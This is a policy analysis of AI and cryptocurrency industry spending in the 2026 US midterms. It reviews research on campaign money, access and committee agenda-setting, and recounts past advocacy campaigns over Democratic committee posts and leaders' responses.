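A super PAC can make its record look better by supporting candidates who are very likely to win. Fairshake advertised a 92 percent success rate in 2026, but White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the likely winner and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost, including a large share of the $64 million that cryptocurrency donors spent in Ohio trying to keep Sherrod Brown out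 of the Senate.

Spending on a safe seat can make sense to a donor even though it doesn't change the election result, because the lawmaker will be in office next year and will probably remember who helped. The donor is then paying for goodwill, and election results don't measure how much goodwill the money bought.

### Meta's gifts and the $800 million estimate

The money that most directly reached the leaders who influence committee posts came from Meta, not an AI super PAC. Meta gave $10 million to groups tied to the Democratic leadership and the same amount to groups tied to the Republican leadership. Its Democratic donation was nearly as much as the $10.6 million that Leading the Future spent supporting Democrats in all its races combined. Legum took the Meta figure from a *Wall Street Journal* report.

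Legum also wrote that the technology industry's billionaires had spent more than $800 million on the elections, mostly to help Republicans. He didn't explain how he reached that total, but his examples suggest that he counted anything a technology billionaire spent on the elections, whatever the purpose. By his account, Elon Musk spent more than $200 million, about a quarter of the total, against James Talarico, the Democrat who won the Texas Senate race.

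The $800 million estimate is plausible as a measure of political spending from technology fortunes. In *Tech Influence Watch*, White counted $526.6 million in contributions from AI and cryptocurrency donors by October, and she didn't track every technology billionaire. The 20 largest donors of any kind had given $1.2 billion by late August, according to a *New York Times* analysis that RecentlyHeard reproduced in *Meet The Megadonors Who Have Poured $1.2 Billion Into The Midterms* (2026). But the estimate is a poor measure of pressure over AI laws. Musk had many reasons to want a Republican Senate, so his giving is weaker evidence of that pressure than spending by a super PAC that exists to win a national AI framework.

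Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) gives a narrower figure, more than $180 million from AI companies and their leaders to super PACs and dark money groups linked to the industry. The center wants much tighter limits on political money, but its total is useful because it includes donors on both sides of the AI debate. These figures differ so much largely because they cover different things, which people who quote them often don't mention.

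| Amount | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $37.6 million | Spending by Leading the Future's network on 50 races | Citation Needed |
| $79 million | Spending by all AI super PACs on 68 seats | Stan |
| More than $180 million | Gifts from AI companies and their leaders to industry-linked groups | Campaign Legal Center |
| $250 million | Spending by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs | White |
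| $526.6 million | Contributions from AI and cryptocurrency companies and individuals, to October | White |
| More than $800 million | Spending by technology billionaires, with no published method | Legum |

Adding these amounts together would count many dollars more than once. Andreessen's $25 million, for example, is counted as a contribution when he gives it to Leading the Future and again as an expenditure when Think Big spends it on advertising.

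### Why donors and lawmakers tend to agree

Lawmakers who receive an industry's money usually vote its way more often than lawmakers who don't. This would happen even if the money had no effect, because donors prefer to help people who already agree with them.

Suppose 50 of 100 lawmakers favor preemption and 50 oppose it. A company PAC gives to 40 of the supporters and 10 of the opponents, and nobody changes their mind. Then 80 percent of the recipients vote for the preemption bill, compared with 20 percent of the others. If a watchdog group published those accurate percentages, readers would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the PAC had bought votes.

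Researchers call this reverse causation, since the lawmaker's position brings in the money and not the other way around. Adjusting for party and past votes helps, but a company's lobbyists may know things about a lawmaker's views that aren't in any database. Other factors can also produce both the money and the vote. For example, a representative from San Jose has many constituents who work in technology, and they donate to her and expect her to protect their jobs.

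The best studies use an event that changes who gives, or what a lawmaker's office knows about the giver, for reasons unrelated to the lawmaker's opinions. They have worked best for measuring how money affects access, meaning who gets to talk to whom. The effect of money on votes is harder to measure, and its effect on how a chair controls the agenda is harder still.

### Money and meetings

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published the best-known test of access in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). They worked with CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group that was seeking support for a bill. The group asked 191 congressional offices to meet with local supporters, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. Each request described the supporters, at random, as either local constituents or local campaign donors.

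Of the offices that thought the visitors were ordinary constituents, 2.4 percent provided a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 12.5 percent of the offices that knew the visitors were donors. The descriptions were assigned at random, so the offices' prior opinions of the bill can't explain the gap.

Those percentages represent only about eight offices in the donor group and three in the other, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger than a factor of five. The offices were also dealing with a grassroots group. A company such as Google would probably get a meeting anyway, because legislators want to know what it is building. Schumer invited technology executives to his 2023 forums for much the same reason. Kalla and Broockman's result may therefore matter more to the groups' own members, who are competing for legislators' remaining time.

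Meetings can affect policy even when the legislator does no favor in return. A chair who hears from five companies and one civil rights group will know the companies' objections to an audit requirement in detail, and may sincerely come to share them. But the experiment didn't track what happened after the meetings, so it can't show whether the donors persuaded anyone.

Former staff can also provide access, which a list of a chair's campaign donors would not show. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found in *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012) that the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator fell by 24 percent when that senator left office. The lobbyists still had the same expertise, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection.

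### Money and votes

The evidence that contributions change recorded votes is much weaker. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). In three out of four instances, contributions had no statistically significant effect or were associated with votes against the donor's wishes.

They also did their own analysis of how often members of Congress voted with business. Members who received more business money voted with business more often, but most of the relationship disappeared after they accounted for party and district, and it weakened further when they compared the same member at different times. They concluded that a lawmaker's own beliefs, voters and party explain nearly all of the voting.

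Their title refers to the old puzzle of why political contributions total so little. Candidates, parties and political groups raised about $3 billion for the 2000 elections, when the federal government spent close to $2 trillion a year. If contributions could reliably buy a share of that spending, companies should have given far more. The three suggested that most donors give because they enjoy taking part, as people do when they give to charities or sports teams.

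Thomas Stratmann challenged this reading in *Some Talk* (2005). Many of the studies in the review were too small to detect a modest effect, so he pooled their results, and the combined evidence pointed to some influence on votes. But pooling can't remove a bias that most of the studies share, such as reverse causation.

In *Quid Pro Quo?* (2020), Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch tested whether companies benefit when candidates they support win. They looked at very close elections, where the outcome is nearly a matter of luck. If supporting a winner brought valuable favors, a company's share price should rise when its candidate barely won, compared with when its candidate barely lost. They found no such gain on average.

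This is good evidence that ordinary corporate donations don't buy ordinary members of Congress. It is less useful for judging committee chairs, because few of them come from such closely contested seats, and the average could hide a large benefit in the rare case where a company's ally controls the bill that matters most to it. Stock prices also leave out private companies, which included OpenAI during the 2026 campaign.

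All this research is also an imperfect guide to the present dispute because it deals mostly with recorded votes and contributions capped by law, while the groups are worried about bills that never get a vote and super PACs that can spend unlimited amounts.

### Money and the agenda

A chair can help a donor by not scheduling a bill, softening a draft before markup or inviting friendly witnesses. Recorded votes would not show any of this. Researchers have therefore studied whether donors act as if these powers are worth paying for, and have found that donors do.

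Alexander Fouirnaies and Andrew Hall assembled records on committee posts and campaign money in all 99 state legislative chambers from 1988 to 2014, with more than 440,000 observations. In *How Do Interest Groups Seek Access to Committees?* (2018), they compared changes in donations to legislators after they gained a post with changes for colleagues who had not gained one. Interest groups gave more to legislators who joined the committees that regulated them. They also moved considerable sums to legislators who gained procedural power, such as chairs and party leaders.

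In *When Are Agenda Setters Valuable?* (2018), Fouirnaies studied chairs and party leaders using more than 45,000 observations, each covering one legislator in one session. Industries systematically directed money to the chairs who oversaw them. The extra money that came with such a post grew sharply over the period. When states relaxed their contribution limits, chairs and party leaders gained more than other legislators.

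In *Money in Exile* (2016), Eleanor Neff Powell and Justin Grimmer studied how donations change when members of Congress lose a committee seat against their will. A party that loses many House seats in an election also loses committee seats, and its most junior committee members usually have to leave. These members lose power over the industries under the committee's authority, though their opinions don't change. Powell and Grimmer found that those industries cut their donations to the removed members and gave to the new members from the other party. Donors with a partisan purpose increased their support for the removed members, presumably because they now needed help.

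Business donations in these studies followed committee posts. That counts against the simplest reverse-causation account, in which companies only reward people who share their views, because the exiled members' views hadn't changed. It doesn't prove that the donors got anything. A company might give to each new chair because its competitors do, or because its lobbyists want to appear active.

Some older and smaller studies come closer to showing the effects of money inside a committee. For *Buying Time* (1990), Richard Hall and Frank Wayman examined three bills in three House committees. They found that members who had received money from interested groups, and already leaned their way, spoke more, negotiated more and offered more amendments. Members of Congress have little time, so a donor can gain a lot by getting a quiet ally to work on a bill, even if the ally's final vote would be the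 same either way.

Amy McKay's *Buying Amendments?* (2020) compared requests in lobbyists' letters with the amendments that senators proposed when the Finance Committee worked on the 2010 health care law. Senators were more likely to sponsor an amendment a lobbyist had requested if the lobbyist had given them money. Neither study assigned donations at random, so reverse causation is still a problem for both. But both examined the right stage, when members are still writing the bill.

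Research on AI lobbying in particular is newer and mostly descriptive. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen named agenda-setting as a way for companies to influence regulation, and 13 named direct advocacy. The agenda-setting result is relevant to committee posts because a chair largely decides what lawmakers discuss. Experts can be wrong about what works, though, and some may have talked mainly about the cases that annoyed them.

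### Threats that never appear in the filings

A super PAC can also influence a lawmaker without spending anything. Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan explain how in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013). Suppose a group tells a chair that it will spend $5 million to help her opponent if she brings a certain bill to markup. If she believes the threat and drops the bill, the group gets what it wanted and keeps its money. Campaign records show no contribution to her and no spending against her.

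This could partly explain why there is so little money in politics. It also means a lawmaker who receives no industry donations could still be under heavy pressure from the industry. The theory can't show how often this happens, since a lawmaker who gives in has every reason to say she changed her mind on the merits.

The $8 million campaign against Bores made a threat of this kind more believable. Any Democrat thinking of sponsoring a strict AI bill could see what had happened to a state legislator who passed one. The general election then weakened the threat. White argues that much of the cryptocurrency industry's influence came from lawmakers' fear of its super PACs, and that its losses in November reduced that fear. The same probably applies to Leading the Future, which began the election campaign with about $100 million, by its own account, and ended it with a little over $20 million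 and an embarrassing defeat in South Carolina. But $20 million would still pay for two more campaigns like the one against Bores.

Committee chairs are less exposed than most members because they tend to come from safe seats and can raise plenty of money themselves. They can still lose a primary, where a few thousand votes may decide the result and a few million dollars of advertising can have a large effect. Supporters of regulation now have money to defend a chair whom Leading the Future attacks, as they defended Bores, but she would then depend on another group of AI donors.

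### What this means for choosing a chair

The donations a candidate has received are a poor guide to how they would run a committee. Pallone and Cantwell have spent years as the senior Democrats on the committees that oversee the technology industry, and Fouirnaies and Hall's results suggest that part of any industry money they received came because they held those positions. A replacement would soon start receiving it too, so a new chair with no industry donors in January could have a donor list much like Pallone's or Cantwell's by summer.

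Republicans will lose seats on Energy and Commerce in January, and Powell and Grimmer's findings imply that technology companies will probably shift money to the Democrats who take them, almost regardless of what those members think about AI. The FEC filings for 2027 will show whether they do.

Donations are more informative when a member's committee post can't explain them. If a company gave far more to one member than to others of the same seniority on the same committee, it probably expected something from that member in particular, even if only sympathy. Donations that began before a member had any power over the industry are also more informative. Either pattern would justify asking the candidate about specific bills, though it wouldn't prove a deal.

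Party leaders could also limit what donors gain from access, whoever becomes chair. They could ask each prospective chair to publish a list of meetings with companies and their lobbyists, release draft bills several days before a markup, and give critics of the industry a fair share of the witness seats. A chair who agreed would still hear from the companies, but the groups would know about the meetings in time to respond.

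None of this would stop a chair from quietly letting a bill die. To prevent that, the groups would need a public promise to hold a markup on a specific bill by a set date. Whether a chair has industry donors may not predict whether they would make or keep that promise.

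## Earlier campaigns to keep industry allies out of committee posts

Since 2018, advocacy groups have repeatedly asked Democratic leaders to keep industry allies out of committee posts or to deal with their own ties to an industry. The groups usually failed, sometimes because the leader they asked couldn't grant the request alone.

| Request | Who could grant it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Limit corporate-aligned Democrats on five House committees (December 2018) | House steering committee and caucus | Centrists took most new seats on three of the five |
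| Bar recipients of fossil fuel money from a House climate panel (late 2018) | Nancy Pelosi | No ban, but the chair refused the money herself |
| Keep Joe Manchin from the top Democratic energy post in the Senate (December 2018) | Senate Democrats, on their steering committee's advice | Manchin got the post |
| Leave the scheduling of two antitrust bills to another senator (July 2022) | Chuck Schumer | He kept control |
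| Disclose technology money linked to a fundraiser (August 2022) | Chuck Schumer | No known reply |
| Give the top Democratic antitrust post in the House to a supporter of six antitrust bills (April 2023) | Democrats on the Judiciary Committee | An opponent of the bills got it |
| Stay out of AI policy (August 2023) | Chuck Schumer | He went on leading the Senate's work |

### The 2018 letter to Pelosi

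The closest precedent for the November 2026 letter is a letter that 19 groups sent Pelosi on 20 December 2018, six weeks after Democrats won the House. It urged her to limit corporate power on five committees, which Demand Progress' *Progressive Groups Urge Pelosi to Limit Corporate Power on Key Committees* (2018) lists as Appropriations, Energy and Commerce, Financial Services, Intelligence, and Ways and Means. The groups also wanted fewer subcommittee chairs for members "beholden to corporate power". The signers included the Communications Workers of America, the Working Families Party and the Revolving Door Project.

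The groups targeted the Problem Solvers Caucus, a bipartisan group of House members that Josh Gottheimer then co-chaired. They objected that billionaires from private equity and other industries had funded the caucus and No Labels, a centrist organization associated with it. Caucus membership was an easy but crude test, since a member could join for the bipartisanship and still vote to regulate private equity.

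The groups' request was poorly timed because it asked Pelosi to penalize Democrats whose support she had just won and would need again on 3 January. Three weeks earlier, nine Problem Solvers Democrats had agreed to support her for speaker after she accepted changes to House rules, The Washington Times (2018) reported. With about 235 Democrats and 218 votes needed in a full House, she could lose only about 17 Democratic votes.

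In January 2019, Nancy Pelosi announced 26 new members of Appropriations, Energy and Commerce, and Ways and Means, all of whom the steering committee had recommended. In her statement, *Pelosi Announces New Appointments to Committees for the 116th Congress* (2019), she promised a Congress that "works for the public interest instead of the special interests". Fifteen of the 26 belonged to the centrist New Democrat Coalition, according to The Intercept's *Progressives Fought for Key Committee Spots, but Centrist New Dems Came Out* (2019). At least two, Tom Suozzi of New York and Darren Soto of Florida, were in the Problem Solvers Caucus.

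The Congressional Progressive Caucus, which represents the party's left wing in the House, did somewhat better by bargaining inside the chamber. It asked for about 40 percent of the Democratic seats on four major committees, to match its share of House Democrats. The caucus said Pelosi had committed to this and that it had met its targets on three of the four. The Intercept's figures suggest that the exception was Energy and Commerce, the most important of the four for AI, where the progressive share rose only from 29 to 31 percent.

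The targets were easier to meet than they looked, because almost any House Democrat could join the Progressive Caucus. Thirteen of the 26 new members belonged to it, but five of those were also New Democrats. Waleed Shahid of Justice Democrats, a group that recruits left-wing candidates, said the numbers "won't mean much if being progressive means nothing". He wanted the caucus to set stricter membership conditions, such as refusing corporate PAC money, before it bargained for seats. The 2026 request for lawmakers "committed" to AI safeguards has the same weakness, because that label is also easy to claim.

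### Ocasio-Cortez's three attempts

The best-known contest that winter was for a seat on Ways and Means, which writes tax law. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York wanted to replace Joe Crowley, whom she had beaten in a primary. The committee customarily keeps one seat for a member from New York City. Suozzi qualified because his district, though mostly on Long Island, included a few blocks of Queens. The Intercept (2018) reported before the decision that he also cited his training as an accountant and lawyer and the harm the 2017 Republican tax law had done to his district.

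Suozzi got the seat. No newcomer to Congress won a place on any of the three committees, so Democratic leaders had a reason unrelated to her politics for passing over Ocasio-Cortez. Her being new wasn't an overwhelming reason, since Suozzi had served only one term himself.

Justice Democrats campaigned for her and other progressives, and activists organized petitions and marched on Pelosi's office. Jamie Raskin, who sat on the steering committee, thought they were wrong to focus on Pelosi. He told The Intercept that supporters had to "organize a movement within each of the regions", because regional groups of House Democrats drove the choice of new members. The groups behind the 2026 letter could reasonably ask Raskin, who is now in line to chair Judiciary, how to organize that regional support.

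Ocasio-Cortez went to Financial Services instead, a committee that Democrats had struggled to fill. In December 2020 she sought a seat on Energy and Commerce, but the steering committee chose Kathleen Rice, another New Yorker, by 46 votes to 13 in a secret ballot, according to Newsday. She got onto Energy and Commerce in January 2025. The steering committee filled six of the seven open seats, including hers, and left ten members to compete for the last one, according to E&E News' *Ocasio-Cortez lands spot on Energy and Commerce*.

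By then Ocasio-Cortez was starting her fourth term, as Rice had been when she won. Her experience and the number of openings could therefore explain her success even if the party's opinion of her politics hadn't changed. The new House has many more openings than usual, which should help newer members whether or not they want strict AI rules.

### A ban on fossil fuel money

While the steering committee was filling seats on the older committees, climate activists wanted Pelosi to create a select committee to draft a Green New Deal, a program of public investment to cut greenhouse gas emissions. They asked her to exclude from it anyone who took money from fossil fuel companies. Unlike the request about corporate-aligned Democrats, this was a written standard that anyone could check against campaign filings.

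Pelosi could have granted the request, since the House rules provided for a climate committee of 15 members appointed by the Speaker (Harrilchak, 2019, *House Democrats Unveil the New Select Committee on the Climate Crisis*). She also chose its chair, Kathy Castor of Florida.

Castor first responded to the proposed ban by saying, "I don't think you can do that under the First Amendment, really". The objection was weak, because parties routinely choose committee members for political reasons and no member has a constitutional right to a particular seat. *Likely Head of Global Warming Committee Will Reject Fossil Fuel Donations* (Kotch, 2018) reported that she soon called the remark "inartful". Her spokesperson said she would refuse contributions from the fossil fuel industry herself, to "build confidence in her leadership", but wouldn't require other members to do the same. He didn't immediately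 say whether she would also refuse money from the industry's employees.

The House adopted no ban, and the committee had no power to approve legislation or issue subpoenas. Castor said she had wanted both powers but thought the matter "has been negotiated with the standing committee chairs", according to The Independent. Frank Pallone, who was about to take over Energy and Commerce, had opposed a Green New Deal committee. Ro Khanna accused him of holding up an unrelated rural broadband bill because Khanna supported the committee. The established chairs protected their authority in 2018, and some committee leaders in line for chairs in 2026 have resisted an AI select committee for the same reason.

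In February 2019 Pelosi named the panel's nine Democrats. In the 2018 elections they and their PACs had received nearly $238,000 from oil, gas and electric utility interests, according to *Select committee Dems still rely on fossil fuels* (Hiar, 2019). About $190,000 of this came from utilities, some of which didn't rely mainly on fossil fuels, so the activists' rule would have covered less than the total. Of the nine, only Mike Levin of California had signed a pledge to refuse fossil fuel money.

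The pledge had 41 signers in the House, all Democrats, so Pelosi could have filled the nine seats with signers several times over. The rule was workable, though she would have had to leave out Castor and other members she wanted.

Castor made some concessions to the activists. She refused contributions, and she and her husband sold their shares in a fund that invested mostly in utilities. They then bought more than $15,000 of stock in Berkshire Hathaway, a conglomerate that had refused to give up its fossil fuel assets. A ban on campaign donations wouldn't have applied to either investment, so groups that want a similar rule for AI would have to decide whether it covers stock.

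### Two posts that nobody else took

Environmental groups made a narrower request to Schumer in December 2018, asking him to give the top Democratic post on the Senate's Energy and Natural Resources Committee to anyone except Joe Manchin of West Virginia. Grist reported that Manchin had received nearly $750,000 from the mining industry and more than $419,000 from oil and gas companies since entering the Senate. Members of the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate group, protested outside Schumer's New York office.

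Manchin got the post through seniority, not because Schumer singled him out. Maria Cantwell had left it to become the top Democrat on Commerce, which is why she is now in line to chair that committee. Manchin ranked fifth in seniority, but the other three senators ahead of him, Ron Wyden, Bernie Sanders and Debbie Stabenow, chose to keep their leading posts on other committees, according to Dillon (2018), in *Manchin will officially become key energy gatekeeper*.

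Any of those three senators could have stopped Manchin by claiming the post. Sanders agreed with the activists on climate but faced little public pressure to take it. Grist suggested this might be because several of the groups were close to him. The activists instead pressed Schumer, who would have had to persuade colleagues to set seniority aside and would have risked offending Manchin, whose vote he needed.

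Chris Murphy of Connecticut defended the choice by saying that nobody in the caucus "has a veto over climate policy". Manchin nearly had one after the 2020 elections produced a 50–50 Senate. This was mainly because Democrats needed his vote on the floor, which would have given him the same power on any committee.

A similar campaign took place in the House in 2023, this time over Big Tech. David Cicilline of Rhode Island, the top Democrat on the antitrust subcommittee, was leaving Congress. In April, 25 groups wrote to the Judiciary Committee, with a copy to Jeffries, about who should succeed him in that post (*HJC letter on Cicilline replacement*, 2023). The signers included Demand Progress's sister organization, the Demand Progress Education Fund. The groups wanted someone who had voted in committee for all six bills in the June 2021 antitrust package and had left no doubt about supporting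 them on the floor.

This request was better designed than the letter to Pelosi. The groups wrote to the committee whose Democrats would make the choice, and anyone could check the committee votes. Floor support was harder to judge because the House never voted on most of the package, but the committee votes alone were enough to rule out Lou Correa of California, who had voted against the bills.

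Correa got the post anyway. Kuster (2023), who chaired the New Democrat Coalition, recommended him in a letter that praised his experience as a banker, lawyer and real estate broker but did not mention the technology companies or the six bills. That June, The American Prospect reported that nobody had stepped forward to challenge him. The groups had a good test, but no candidate who met it wanted the job. Correa's office later said he had won the unanimous support of the committee's Democrats.

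Activists then tried to get Correa removed. In September 2023 the lobbying arm of the Progressive Change Campaign Committee sent a mailer calling him "Big Tech's Best Friend in Congress" to more than 36,000 constituents. In The Hill's *Progressive campaign blasts California Democrat as ‘Big Tech’s Best Friend’*, his spokesperson responded that Republicans controlled the agenda and that Correa would debate the bills if they came up. That November Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, asked Jeffries to remove him. By 2024 Democratic operatives were discussing a super PAC to defeat him, according to NOTUS's *The Very Secret — But Very Loud — Campaign*. NOTUS also found that he had received $7,500 from PACs associated with Amazon, Meta and Google since taking over, about what one would expect from research on donations and committee posts.

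Correa kept the post until the end of that Congress. In January 2025 it went to Jerrold Nadler, who had chaired the full committee when it approved the six bills, according to House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Raskin Announces House Judiciary Subcommittee Ranking Members* (2025). Nadler had just given up the top post on the full committee to Raskin and outranked Correa, so seniority probably did more to displace Correa than 18 months of campaigning. The campaign may still have made the change easier for Correa's colleagues to accept.

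Nadler is leaving Congress, so the post will be vacant again in January 2027, and this time the winner will be a chair. The groups could reuse their test, but they would need to ask members who joined the committee after 2021 about a current bill, because those members never had a chance to vote on the six bills.

### Asking Schumer about his own ties

In the summer of 2022, the two antitrust bills that had cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee were waiting for Schumer to schedule votes. One of his daughters lobbied for Amazon and the other worked for Meta, and both companies opposed the bills. On 22 July, 15 groups including Demand Progress asked him to let his deputy, Dick Durbin, decide whether and when to hold the votes, according to Fight for the Future's *Chuck Schumer should recuse himself from Big Tech votes* (2022).

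Schumer didn't hand the decision to Durbin. Earlier that year, his spokesperson had denied that the senator's daughters' jobs would affect the bills and said he was "championing these issues both legislatively and with his appointments to federal agencies", according to The Intercept's *Chuck Schumer “Working Closely With Senator Klobuchar” to Whip Votes* (2022).

On 9 August, Demand Progress and 14 other groups made a smaller request, asking Schumer to say whether technology companies, or people connected with them, had given or would give money in connection with a 26 July fundraiser for his leadership PAC. Politicians use these funds mainly to help colleagues' campaigns. Demand Progress' *Schumer Should Disclose $$ From Big Tech* (2022) also asked what the donors wanted in return.

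The rest of the request would have been a small concession. PACs already report larger donors to the Federal Election Commission, so he would mainly have been releasing the names sooner. The groups also asked about any contributions he had solicited for advocacy organizations, including dark money groups, and voters would have learned something new from his answer.

Schumer doesn't seem to have replied. Common Dreams covered the letter but quoted only a statement from the previous week, in which a spokesperson said he "plans to bring it up for a vote". He never brought the platform bill to a vote. Nine days after the letter, Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Steps Up Gifts to Lawmakers Mulling Antitrust Crackdown* (2022) reported that lobbyists and executives for companies opposed to the bill had given his campaign about $30,000. The top lobbyists for Apple, Amazon and Google's parent company had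 given him nothing in the two previous election cycles. The sum was small for a Senate leader, but the change gave the groups good reason to ask who was trying to get his attention.

Republicans took up the argument a year later. In August 2023 the Bull Moose Project, the New York Young Republican Club and other groups asked Schumer to withdraw from AI policy because of his daughters' jobs. They argued in their letter, which appears in the club's *The NYYRC Signs Letter Calling for Sen. Schumer’s Recusal* (2023), that Meta and Amazon were trying to dominate the AI market and that Schumer's failure to schedule the antitrust votes had made the concern more serious. Republican groups had an obvious interest in weakening the Democratic leader, but progressive groups had made nearly the same case against him in 2022.

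Fox News asked Schumer's office for comment and reported that it had not replied. It also noted that his daughter Alison might no longer work at Meta. Schumer went ahead with his AI Insight Forums and roadmap. Demand Progress' *Statement on Sen. Schumer's AI Roadmap* criticized the roadmap, but for its "disappointing guidelines" and what they implied about the need for state action.

Both recusal letters cited Schumer's 2014 decision to withdraw from Congress's consideration of Comcast's bid for Time Warner Cable. He had welcomed Comcast's commitment to keep jobs in Buffalo if the deal went through, and the website LittleSis then reported that his brother had worked on it. Schumer's office said he hadn't known and would withdraw "to avoid any appearance of bias", HuffPost (2014) reported.

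That was a useful precedent for the principle but a poor guide to what Schumer would agree to later. Federal regulators review mergers and Congress doesn't vote on them, so he gave up little more than a chance to comment or take part in a hearing. Withdrawing from AI policy would have kept the majority leader out of much of the Senate's work on defense, research and commerce. The 2022 request was more reasonable because it covered only two bills and named a senator who could take over, but it still would have required him to give up his main power over those bills.

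### What made the difference

The Problem Solvers won their rule changes because Pelosi needed their votes, while the groups opposing the caucus had no votes to offer. A bloc of nine would have much less power over Jeffries in January 2027, since he could lose at least 41 Democrats and still have 218 votes for speaker. Nine votes could matter much more in a steering committee or among the Democrats on one committee, so the groups need allies there.

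Seniority protected Manchin only because the senators ahead of him kept their existing posts, and it later helped Nadler displace Correa. A vacancy therefore helps groups opposing a candidate only if someone they find acceptable wants the post and can beat the next person in line. The groups need to find that person before they publicly object to someone else.

A leader can enforce a public rule that applies to everyone without singling out a colleague, and any prospective chair who won't follow it has to explain why. Castor made a constitutional argument, then dropped it and promised to refuse the money herself. But leaders can still decline to act. Pelosi could have imposed a rule on the climate panel but didn't, and Jeffries kept his AI commission's co-chairs after the Revolving Door Project and its allies asked for people with better records on consumer and worker protection.

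These cases are too few to establish a success rate. Groups are more likely to publish a letter when private requests have failed, and a leader who quietly drops a candidate after a phone call leaves no public record of the groups' success. The known cases may therefore make outside pressure look less effective than it is. The groups' gains are also hard to attribute to their campaigns, since Ocasio-Cortez might have reached Energy and Commerce, and Correa might have lost his post, without them.

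## What Democratic leaders have done since the letter

Neither Schumer nor Jeffries seems to have answered the letter publicly. This doesn't mean they rejected it, since party leaders get many such appeals after an election and often reply privately or not at all. Demand Progress's announcement named no lawmakers, so no one else had a specific accusation to answer.

In the month after the letter, both Democratic leaders won their leadership elections and promised investigations, and Schumer promised a broad AI bill. He also made one appointment that could affect who gets seats on the main AI committees.

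### Two leadership elections

House Democrats nominated Jeffries for speaker by 251 votes to 11, which left him owing little to any one faction. Schroppe (2026) reports in *Jeffries previews Democrats' five opening moves* that Jeffries's early agenda includes health care, and expected him to have to plan around President Trump. Jeffries was still waiting for the AI framework that Lieu had promised him by the end of the year.

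Schumer faced a challenge from Van Hollen, who entered the race for Senate Democratic leader on 12 November, a week after the groups announced their letter. It was the first contested election for the post in more than three decades, according to ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). Schumer won the secret ballot on 1 December by 38 votes to 12. Democrats will have 56 senators in January, so six votes are unaccounted for, and ABC News couldn't establish whether those senators were absent or abstained.

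Only six senators and senators-elect had publicly backed Van Hollen before the vote, so at least half of his 12 votes came from people who had not declared their support. Two of them, Peter Welch of Vermont and Ed Markey of Massachusetts, explained their votes afterwards in *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer* (Lee, 2026). Welch said his constituents wanted change, and Markey said it was important for the caucus to have a choice. Neither mentioned AI in the remarks Lee quoted. Other senators were frustrated that Schumer's long tenure left them little room to advance. The 12 votes are therefore a poor measure of how many senators want strict AI rules, and some of the 38 who chose Schumer may want them too.

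During the leadership contest, some senators withheld public support for Schumer while they negotiated over committee assignments or leadership positions, according to MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). Unlike the advocacy groups, these senators had votes to offer. Schumer may have made promises about seats on Commerce or Judiciary that won't become public until the assignments do.

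### What the two candidates promised on AI

Van Hollen made AI a large part of his campaign. At a news conference on 19 November, he called for mandatory safeguards and for companies to be liable for harm their products cause. He also wanted to change Senate procedures so that bills opposed by powerful companies couldn't stall indefinitely (Popli, 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*). The procedural change came closest to the groups' underlying complaint.

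He gave more detail three days later in a reply to Hickenlooper. According to Bot Mutiny's *Van Hollen AI Plan* (2026), independent evaluators would have to examine the leading companies' models and practices, and developers would be responsible for "risks created by their internal development" as well as for products they release. Demand Progress Action and 19 other organizations had made a similar request to senators in September, asking that outside checks cover models that companies use only internally.

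Van Hollen also wanted to prohibit forms of recursive self-improvement that could let AI systems escape human control. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps build a more capable version of itself, which then does the same. He proposed reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress its own technical advice until lawmakers stopped funding it in 1995. He also said the American Innovation and Choice Online Act deserved consideration by the full Senate, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026). This was an obvious criticism of Schumer, who had never brought that antitrust bill to a vote.

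Van Hollen's letter was a campaign promise and, as Bot Mutiny pointed out, had no bill text, cost estimate or penalties. Schumer offered even less detail. His spokesperson told Giella that Senate Democrats would make AI "a top priority" and were working on "comprehensive legislation" to protect national security, workers and consumers while keeping the country ahead in innovation. The spokesperson took no position on preemption in the quoted statement, so the groups can't tell from it whether they would like the bill.

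Schumer and Van Hollen appeared together after the vote, and Van Hollen said he expected changes in how Congress does business. Schumer has no obligation to adopt his rival's AI plan. But he now leads a caucus in which nearly a quarter of the votes went to someone who campaigned on it, and he might find it easier to adopt a few of its ideas than to have the argument again.

### Appointments

On 3 December, Schumer chose Elizabeth Warren to lead the steering committee, the clearest decision so far that bears on the groups' request. She has long criticized large technology companies, and in 2022 she disagreed with Schumer about whether the antitrust bills could pass. Her selection suggests that he was not trying to protect the industry's allies.

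She will probably have little influence over who chairs the committees, since custom favors seniority and she would need a strong reason to recommend against Cantwell on Commerce or Whitehouse on Judiciary. She will have more freedom with ordinary seats. Senate Democrats are gaining nine members, which should open places on both committees, and one or two appointments could change the result of a close markup.

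Schumer also seems to have regarded the main chairs as settled long before he named her. On 23 November his spokesperson told Giella that Schumer had been working "for months" with incoming committee chairs and other Democrats on an AI agenda. If so, he began planning with the likely chairs before the election and before the groups' letter reached him, which suggests he did not intend to replace them. Senators can still reject a recommendation by secret ballot.

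The House was in much the same position, with Raskin, Garcia and Lofgren already preparing in November for the committees they expected to lead.

### Proposals for a new AI committee

Several Democrats proposed a new committee on AI, though their proposals were for different bodies. A new committee would have no ranking member in line to become chair and no members with seniority, so leaders could choose a chair based on their views on AI. They can rarely do that on Commerce or Energy and Commerce.

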